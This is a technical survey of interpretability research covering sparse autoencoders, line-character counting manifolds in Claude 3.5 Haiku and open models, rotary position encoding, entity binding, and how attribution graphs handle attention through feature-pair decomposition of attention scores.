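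The paper compares these designs with SAEs trained on single tokens, using the same billion tokens of text and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 percent for an ordinary SAE. In a test of matching passages from the same document that shared few words, Cross-Chunk had the right passage among its top five choices 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a Temporal SAE, the best token-level design.

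The backtracking results are particularly useful because features for reasoning often turn out to be features for words such as "wait". After the researchers removed such cues, Mean-Chunk still found 66 percent of backtracking cases, while both token-level SAEs found less than 5 percent. Averaging the vectors first seems to have preserved signs of a changed plan that the token-level features mostly lost. An average can probably detect the change because the model's vectors already reflect it and continue to do so for some time.

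A third design, Joint-Chunk, uses half of its dictionary to predict the neighbouring chunk and the whole dictionary to reconstruct the current chunk. It resembles the nested SAE, but neither half has to reconstruct single tokens.

### Which properties suit an average

As a rough rule, averaging over tokens suits properties that would survive the removal of any one sentence, which usually include a reply's language, subject, tone and persona. Removing a single sentence can eliminate a dangerous request in a large codebase, an invented date or a hidden instruction, so detecting these requires readings at single positions or in short windows. The detection threshold must then account for the number of positions, because a longer text gives more chances for a false alarm.

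Some properties become clear only when a passage is complete, such as whether a statement is true or a reply follows a rule. The last token is a natural place to look for these if the probe was fitted there. The order of the probe's readings matters when a conversation escalates or a model changes its answer halfway through, so an auditor should keep the whole sequence.

Using both a mean and a windowed maximum would cover more of these cases and add little computation once the model has produced its vectors. But it would still miss some information that depends on how separate facts fit together. For example, if a text mentions Alice, Bob, a red key and a blue key, pooled scores can show that all four are present, but not who has which key unless the model has already combined each person and key in a single vector.

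## How models represent position, counts and which items belong together

Models write some information about several tokens, such as the number of characters in the current line, into a single vector. They handle other information, such as the distance between two tokens, inside the attention calculation, where a tool that reads residual vectors can't access it. They handle pairings, such as who has which key, partly in vectors and partly in the attention calculation.

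### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break. This is difficult because the model's input is a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

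In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines hold up to about 50 characters, and the text stops 42 characters into a line, at the words "also called". In one version, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model should write it, and in the other it is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line.

To compute the count, the model starts with the length of each token, which the token's vector already encodes before the first layer. Heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over the most recent tokens, so their attention on the line break depends on how many tokens have passed. Each head's output converts this attention into a number of characters, at roughly four per token, and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads shift their attention at different points,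 which makes their sum more precise. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Why the count forms a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe can still read the count from one of these vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so we can't conclude from the probe's fit that the model has a single direction for the count, whose strength grows with the count.

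Representing the count along a single direction would work badly. Either the 150 counts would be so close together that noise blurs them, or the highest ones would need enormous strengths. The count would also be hard to compare with the line width. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if both quantities were points on a straight line, the score would be proportional to the count times the width. That product keeps growing as the count rises and doesn't peak when the two are nearly equal.

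A curve solves this because a matrix can rotate it. Take a simplified version with two dimensions. The query places the count $c$ on a circle at an angle of $\omega c$, and the key places the width $w$ at an angle of $\omega w$. If the head's weights turn the query further by $\omega\varepsilon$, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(w - c - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain.

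In Haiku, the vector at each line break encodes the width of the line that has just ended. Certain heads rotate the vector for the current line's character count so that they attend most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so the model needs several heads with different offsets to separate all the distances that matter. Near the end of the model, the vectors for the remaining space and for the length of the next word are almost perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. That boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

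Packing 150 counts into six dimensions makes the vectors for neighbouring counts similar. Vectors for counts somewhat further apart point in opposing directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. A probe trained to recognize a count of 60 therefore also responds weakly to some counts far from 60.

### Changing the count and inducing errors

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened. Removing the main dimensions of the curve from one early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and hardly affected other tokens. They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one:

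$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector over all tokens with a count of $c$. They made this edit in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six lower to keep the two consistent. The edit changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted it to the six dimensions.

The mechanism also suggested a way to mislead the model. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to code, so it may be a sensible place to restart a count. Without "@@", the model gave the line break in the "aluminum" example a probability of 0.79. Inserting the string disrupted that prediction, even though the line's length hadn't changed.

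Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few, nearly all related to code or delimiters, disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is persuasive evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers found the error by studying the heads, and it would have been hard to guess from the text.

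The curve also seems to matter from the time it forms. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width. Removing the dimensions that would later hold the count made no difference early in training, but did more and more harm as the curve took shape.

### What the features show one at a time

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the count, out of a dictionary of ten million trained across several layers of Haiku. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap and grow wider further along the line. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Usually two or three of the features are active at once, so neighbouring counts share features, which avoids the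 most severe support switching seen in the earlier circle example. Rebuilding the vectors from these ten features gives a curve very close to the real one, with slight kinks.

The features therefore represent the count only in combination. At the word "called", two counting features were active, covering roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. To estimate the count from these, an auditor would have to know that the two belong to the same family, what range each covers, and how their relative strengths change from one range to the next.

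Even the researchers struggled to tell apart dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading the texts that activated each one didn't make the differences clear, and they could distinguish the features only after measuring them on synthetic text with known widths. Another family of features responds to how much space was left when a line ended early. This helps predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit would have gone on the previous line. Someone skimming examples could easily label these simply as "newline" features, and an automatic description based on the same kind of examples could be wrong for the same reason.

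Even so, the features worked better than probes and interventions alone, which the team had first used to try to understand the behaviour, with little progress. They hadn't thought to separate the count from the line width, didn't expect the width to appear only at line breaks, and began with probes for a single direction. They learned from the features which quantities to look for. They call the remaining burden a "complexity tax" because the feature-based account is true but has far more parts than the curve does.

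A larger dictionary could add to this burden if, as Michaud and colleagues worry, training keeps assigning features to a common curve as long as each one lowers the error a little. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that the standard objective favours using more directions than are needed to span a concept with several dimensions.

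This mostly didn't happen for the character count, where dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. Some features did split by line width. Of three features that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one was active at all widths, one was more active on long lines, and one was more active on lines that were almost full.

### Results on open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the study on models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe for the count at every layer.

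| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64 to 75% across Gemma 3 sizes | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12 to 20% across GPT-2 sizes | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

Size doesn't explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20 percent of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64 percent. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains.

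The averages form a smooth curve in both Haiku and the open models, but the layers and number of dimensions differ. In Haiku, the count could be read almost perfectly after the first two layers, whereas the best layer in the open models was never one of the first two. Three dimensions captured most of the variance in the stronger open models, compared with six in Haiku.

Using a single line width may explain part of this. If every line is 150 characters wide, the count also determines how many characters remain. A probe for the count can then use the model's estimate of the remaining space, which appears only after attention has compared the count with the width. That would favour later layers. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, which separates the two quantities.

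The Gemma 3 result is a reason for caution about linear probes. Models in this family place most line breaks correctly, and the averages for Gemma 3 4B fit almost entirely in three dimensions, yet the probe reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49. A linear probe relies on a single direction that rises steadily with the count, so it can do poorly on a strongly curved representation even if the model encodes the count.

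T-Tech also examined public SAEs. The 20 features that varied most with position peaked at points spread over nearly the whole line. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions of the selected features were enough to reproduce the curve closely. The automatic descriptions of these features were plausible but often missed their role in tracking position, so the labelling problem isn't limited to Anthropic's model or dictionary.

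### Brackets, tables and other ordered quantities

The neat tiling doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structures in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the vectors for each value of a quantity and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance. For the two Gemma models, they also counted how many of the 20 most relevant SAE features had a clear peak, meaning a maximum more than three times the feature's average.

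| Quantity | Dimensions needed | Features with a clear peak (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 |
| Indentation in Python code | 2 to 3 | 7, 8 |
| Row of a table | 1 to 4 | 8, 10 |
| Size of a number | 4 to 5 | 12, 10 |

Table columns also needed only one dimension. Bassi and Tomar conclude that a clean curve with tiled features appears when a model can compute the quantity from the current token, as they think it can for brackets and columns. The structure is less clean when the model has to combine information from several positions, as it does for indentation and rows. The structure breaks down for the size of a number, where no feature rose or fell steadily with size.

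This rule doesn't fit the best example, the character count, which has the cleanest tiling even though it depends on every token since the last line break. Bracket depth is also a strange example of a local quantity, because a closing bracket is the same character at depth 2 and at depth 7.

The evidence on brackets is also weaker than the table suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 clearly stood apart. One dimension would capture most of the variance in such data even if the model only distinguished text inside brackets from text outside them. The probe for depth was right 99 percent of the time on its training data but only 53 to 57 percent on new data. In the larger Gemma model, brackets had no more features with clear peaks than the other quantities did. Bassi and Tomar show that tiling isn't universal, but it is still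 unclear what determines where it appears. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model's representation of the count is so tidy because breaking lines is a common task that models do well.

Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the main dimensions hold the information by replacing a token's values in three of them with those of a token that had a different label. For table columns in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.18, while replacing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They measured the effect on the probe, not on what the model wrote, so the result is weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku.

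Finding one of these structures may not help an auditor with another. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined several ordered domains in a pretrained model, including size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". It found that each domain had its own subspace, with no general direction for order.

### Distance inside the attention score

A model has to compute the character count and store it in the residual stream before later layers can use it. Distance between tokens needs no such storage in models that use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. These models split a query or key of $d$ numbers into $d/2$ pairs and treat each pair as a point on a plane. At position $p$, they rotate pair $f$ by the angle $p\,\theta_f$. In the usual version, which *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out,

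$$\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}, \qquad f = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

where $b$ is typically 10,000. Let $R_p$ be the matrix that performs all these rotations at position $p$. The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The second form follows because rotating back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps is the same as rotating by $j-i$ steps, so the two positions affect the score only through their difference. *CRoPE* (2026) gives essentially this form, with the score written in terms of the residual vectors.

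For example, the first pair turns by one radian per token. If the query and key point in the same direction in that pair before rotation, the pair's contribution to the score is proportional to the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at zero tokens, 0.54 at one and −0.99 at three. The last pair turns far more slowly. With $d = 128$ it takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so it barely distinguishes near tokens from far ones. A head can weight the pairs so that its scores are highest for the previous token, higher for nearby text or mostly independent of distance.

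The attention score depends on the distance $j-i$, but $x_i$ and $x_j$ need not encode it. If we moved the same two vectors further apart, the score would change, but an SAE or probe applied to $x_i$ would give the same output. A head can therefore attend to the previous token throughout a document without any feature for "one token back" ever being active.

Models with RoPE can still have information about position in their residual vectors. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces it to the residual stream and to the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, which can make its vector distinctive. If a later head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, the first token gets a weight of $1/p$ at position $p$. The head's output then depends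 on $p$, and later layers can extract the position from it. A probe may therefore find a token's position, but that doesn't mean it has found the information that determines where a particular head attends.

An auditor can count the distance between two tokens in a transcript, but tools that read residual vectors don't show whether or how much that distance affected the model's attention.

### Which attribute goes with which entity

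In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested whether a model uses rotary positions to track which items belong together, which is plausible because related words tend to be close together. Their prompts said which country's capital each person lives in, such as France's for Alice and Thailand's for Bob. They gradually changed the positions that the rotary encoding assigned to Alice and Bob, moving the two past each other. The model's answers hardly changed, so the link between Bob and Thailand must be stored mainly in the model's activation vectors.

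They propose that the model adds a matching identifier to both members of a pair. For the second pair, the activations would be

$$x_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad x_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(2)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the person and the country, and $b_E(2)$ and $b_A(2)$ mark them as belonging to pair 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same identifier.

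To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second identifiers. They then swapped the identifiers in LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, by adding this difference to one item and subtracting it from the other. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the original text supports.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
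|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of identifiers makes the model give the wrong country almost every time, and swapping both restores the original answers. The identifiers also work across tasks. In a version with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with identifiers from the same task, 0.80 with those from a task about fruit and 0.71 with those from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 0.33.

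Later work indicates that an identifier mostly encodes an item's place in a list. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that encodes the order of entities and attributes, and showed that it affects which attributes the model connects to which entities. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes the identifier as a low-dimensional order signal that attention uses to retrieve the answer.

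### Retrieval from longer lists

Two pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

- positional, by its group's place in the list
- lexical, by the word in the question, such as finding whatever goes with "Ann"
- reflexive, by a pointer to the answer word itself.

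The researchers used pairs of prompts to distinguish these possibilities. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second prompt and inserted it into the first. If the vector carries "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If it has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

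In Gemma 2 2B, list position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the start and end of a list of 20. In the middle, it explained only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle of the list with a different method.

The other two mechanisms make up for some of this. Which one matters more depends on the answer's position in its group, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, but the vector for "tea" can contain information about "Tim". Lexical retrieval therefore works well when the answer comes last in its group, and the model relies more on the reflexive pointer when the answer comes first.

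The pointer is different from the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which didn't appear in the original. When they inserted the vector from just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to, but it did answer "cod" when they inserted the vector from one layer later.

They then built a simple formula that combines the three mechanisms to predict how likely the model is to choose each group. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is identical. A formula using list position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that every group is equally likely. Adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened lexical retrieval and blurred the positional signal, especially for the first half of the list. They suggest this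 is one reason models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Whether features for single tokens reveal a pairing

None of these binding studies tested an SAE, but their results imply a good deal about what one could find. Suppose Feng and Steinhardt's formula is exact, and compare their text with one where Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. In both texts, the vectors for the two people and two countries add up to

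$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + f_A(\text{France}) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_E(1) + b_E(2) + b_A(1) + b_A(2)$$

Averaging over these four tokens therefore removes the pairing completely. Taking the maximum of each SAE feature doesn't help either if the SAE has separate features for people, countries and positions in the list, because the same features are active in both texts.

Keeping a reading for every token preserves the pairing. A feature for "second in the list" would be active at both Bob and Thailand, and an auditor could match the two. But nothing in that feature's examples would suggest that the model uses it to link people to where they live, because it would be active at the second item of all kinds of lists. A description such as "items in a list" would be accurate but unhelpful.

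Lexical retrieval is easier for these tools to detect, because the vector at the end of a group must contain some information about the earlier members. For example, a probe at "tea" might also find information about Tim. A reflexive pointer is less informative, since someone who found it would still have to work out which earlier token it points to.

The swaps may also miss part of the binding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied how models update their answers after two boxes exchange contents, using directions estimated from average differences. According to the paper, this approach may underestimate binding information that is nonlinear, is spread over several subspaces or changes form between layers. SAEs and linear probes also rely on fixed directions, so they would have trouble with the same cases.

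In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for binding in the queries and keys, where the matching takes place. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts with nine objects in nine boxes and chose heads that often attended to the correct box. In these heads, box order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity took up nine or ten. Swapping both sets of dimensions between the correct box's key and another box's key moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random dimensions had almost no effect. They found these dimensions by comparing keys that matched the query in order or identity with keys that didn't, so they needed to know in advance which kinds of match to look for.

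## What attribution methods miss when attention is held fixed

Lee and colleagues looked for binding in queries and keys because matching queries against keys determines where a head attends. Attribution graphs leave out this matching because they take the attention pattern on the prompt as given. This omits very little on some prompts, but on others most of the computation goes into determining where to attend.

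### Why the graphs freeze attention

Ameisen and colleagues wanted every link in a graph to have a number, and the numbers on the links into a feature to add up to that feature's input. This works only if features influence each other linearly, so that doubling a source doubles its contribution. They replaced the MLPs with dictionary features, which removed one kind of nonlinearity. Attention patterns and normalization (a step that rescales each vector) are also nonlinear, so they held the attention weights and scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run.

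Unless attention weights are held fixed, it is hard to divide a head's output among earlier features, because the head multiplies a weight by the content it copies, and both depend on those features. If a weight of 0.5 times a content value of 8 gives 4, the multiplication doesn't determine how much of the 4 to attribute to the weight. Methods that hold the weight fixed attribute all of it to the content.

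Attribution methods still commonly freeze attention patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats these patterns as constants when it traces circuits in language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for an image generator, and describes explaining the patterns themselves as a separate, harder problem.

Attribution methods that hold attention fixed miss the effect of changes in the attention weights. Suppose a head at the end of a prompt can attend to two earlier tokens. With an attention weight of 1, the content of the first would add 10 to the model's score for "Paris", and the content of the second would add 10 to its score for "Rome". With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head adds 9 to "Paris" and 1 to "Rome". Swapping the weights reverses these amounts and changes the model's answer, although the content of both tokens stays the same.

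A frozen graph of the first run attributes 9 to the Paris token and 1 to the Rome token. These values are correct, but they don't depend on what produced the attention weights. If a feature for "capital of France" at the last position had increased attention to the Paris token, the graph would not include that effect.

To see what freezing drops, let $a$ be the weight on the first token, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two tokens' contributions to "Paris" minus "Rome", and $s$ the difference between their attention scores. The head's output is $av_1 + (1-a)v_2$, and a small change in it is

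$$a\,\Delta v_1 + (1-a)\,\Delta v_2 + (v_1 - v_2)\,a(1-a)\,\Delta s$$

A graph with frozen attention keeps the first two terms and drops the last. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $v_1$ = 10 and $v_2$ = −10, the dropped term is 1.8 per unit change in $s$. These weights correspond to a score difference of 2.2, so reducing that difference by 4.4 swaps the weights.

The missing term is zero if both tokens have the same content, so freezing attention introduces no error. Otherwise, adding the term back to the graph wouldn't be enough. At an attention weight of 0.999, the term is only 0.02 per unit change in the scores, which makes the scores look unimportant even though a change of 13.8 would reverse the answer. Explaining the choice requires explaining the scores themselves.

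Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where holding attention fixed made their graphs "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before, a common mechanism called induction. The graph also adds up the effects of all the attention heads, so a reader can't tell which heads copied the name.

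### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. They start from the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one. Apart from a constant factor, the score between a query at position $q$ and a key at position $k$ is

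$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues then write each vector in terms of its SAE features, a constant bias $b$ and a reconstruction error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + e_k$$

Substituting these into the score and multiplying out gives

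$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; b^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \varepsilon_{qk}$$

where $\varepsilon_{qk}$ collects every term that contains an error. Each term in the first sum belongs to one feature at the query and one at the key, and shows how much that pair raised or lowered the score. The terms add up exactly to the score, so nothing is lost at this stage, although the error terms have no interpretation.

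With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has a separate score for each pair of positions. Breaking scores down this way is practical only if a few feature pairs dominate. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computed the coefficients of feature pairs for one head and found them quite sparse, with one pair far stronger than any other.

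Reconstruction errors matter more for feature pairs than in an ordinary feature list because they can enter through both the query and the key. Suppose a head's attention score is the product of two projections, one onto a single direction at the query and one onto a single direction at the key. If features account for 80 percent of each projection, feature pairs account for only 64 percent of the score.

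### Finding the heads behind a link

Someone also has to know which head's scores to look at. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to a link between a source feature and a target feature in the next layer:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the target's position to the source's. These "head loadings" still use the attention weight from the original run. They show which heads matter for a link, and the feature pairs then help explain why those heads attended there.

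The calculation needs features at every layer. In the original graphs, a link could skip many layers, and the information could pass through a different head in each. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 choices at each layer, including passing through no head. A link with five layers in between therefore has more than 370,000 possible routes. Putting features at every layer splits these routes into single steps, each with only 12 heads to compare.

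Kamath and colleagues tried three approaches and chose SAEs on the residual stream. The other two replaced or encoded the attention layers' outputs, and their errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. With residual-stream SAEs, however, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so a link in the graph may describe little beyond the model's behaviour on one prompt.

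On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads gave a token a higher attention score if it was a name, and also if it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the score calculations of a selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to edit this many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect with less than half as many edits.

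Several feature pairs can also contribute independently to the same attention score. Suppose the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", and the head attends to "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" with "token after Mary", and another matches aunt-or-uncle names at both positions. The cross terms between these pairs are weak. A single label for why the head attended to "Sue" would therefore leave out part of the reason.

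### How the model chooses option B

Multiple-choice questions are a harder test because the attention pattern largely determines the answer. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The earlier graph for its answer, "B", mainly linked the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. If the model had deliberately chosen a wrong option such as C, the graph would probably look similar, with C in place of B.

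Head loadings narrowed the search to a fairly small group of heads. At the answer's position in the question, these heads responded to features for "correct answer". Those features interacted with both the constant bias and a feature, at the end of the prompt, for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency becomes stronger when the model has to choose one.

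The researchers tested this by changing the "correct answer" features only on the key side. They weakened these features on option B, first alone, then while strengthening them on A, and then while strengthening them on C. The changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism.

This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that option. The "correct answer" features received input from a feature for 1945 as the year the war ended, and from features for the question's mention of the war's end. Error terms hid the details of what came from other tokens. An auditor could use the method to check whether the answer followed the model's mark, but not to fully establish where the mark came from.

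### Different heads for true and false statements

In another case, the heads themselves distinguish a true statement from a false one. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by retrieving the colour of a banana and comparing it with the colour in the question.

Tracing the answer "Yes" backwards led to a feature for correct answers, and from there to one for plausible properties of things. Tracing "No" backwards led to a feature for false statements, and then to one for discordant statements. Both chains led back to similar features on the word "banana", many of them about nouns in general. The differences between those features didn't explain why one prompt activated the feature for plausible properties and the other activated the feature for discordant statements.

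The difference was which heads formed the link. The researchers call the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. Both compare the colour on the query side with "banana" on the key side, but a match has opposite effects on the two groups' scores.

| Colour in the question | Heads that attend more to "banana" | Feature they help activate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | concordance heads | plausible properties of things | Yes |
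| red | discordance heads | discordant statements | No |

A graph that adds up all heads would show a link from "banana" in both cases. It could show that the links lead to different features, but not why, because that depends on the attention scores.

To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the yellow prompt, but only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger edits than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

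The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?" and the false "18+6=23?". The "23" token had features for numbers that go up in steps of five, which raised the concordance heads' scores when the second number was 5 and lowered them when it was 6. Here too, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. Someone looking for a "correct total" feature might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model hadn't checked the answer.

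### What the same heads do on other text

Names such as "concordance head" describe what a head does on a few prompts, and it may do something else on other inputs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining individual heads across large amounts of ordinary text and tries it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of the heads they studied was already known from the line-breaking research, where it helps the model measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, it had three unrelated behaviours:

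- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break.
- In a long word that the model reads as several tokens, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- In a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports treating the behaviours as different. Together, the three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

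The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature pairs for individual years suggested that the head covered them all. But when the researchers tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this cutoff, and a check with only 1776, 1865 and 1945 would also have missed it.

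The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among its most strongly activating examples. It also worked on sentiment classification and on dialogue between two speakers, where it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to use. Luger and colleagues think these may all be one general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test on new examples.

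This head is also an example of how reading features one at a time can mislead. Its key weights map the "correct answer" feature close to features that mark relevant content in other tasks. But these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so an auditor using an SAE would have little reason to group them.

Another head attends to places and people, but more to a mismatch than to matches in a test with cities. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in the same country, though one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other. The figure would be 20 percent by chance.

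In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends less to the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the city that is elsewhere. A probe on the residual stream could detect that a city and country are related, but not that this head responds to the relation by suppressing attention.

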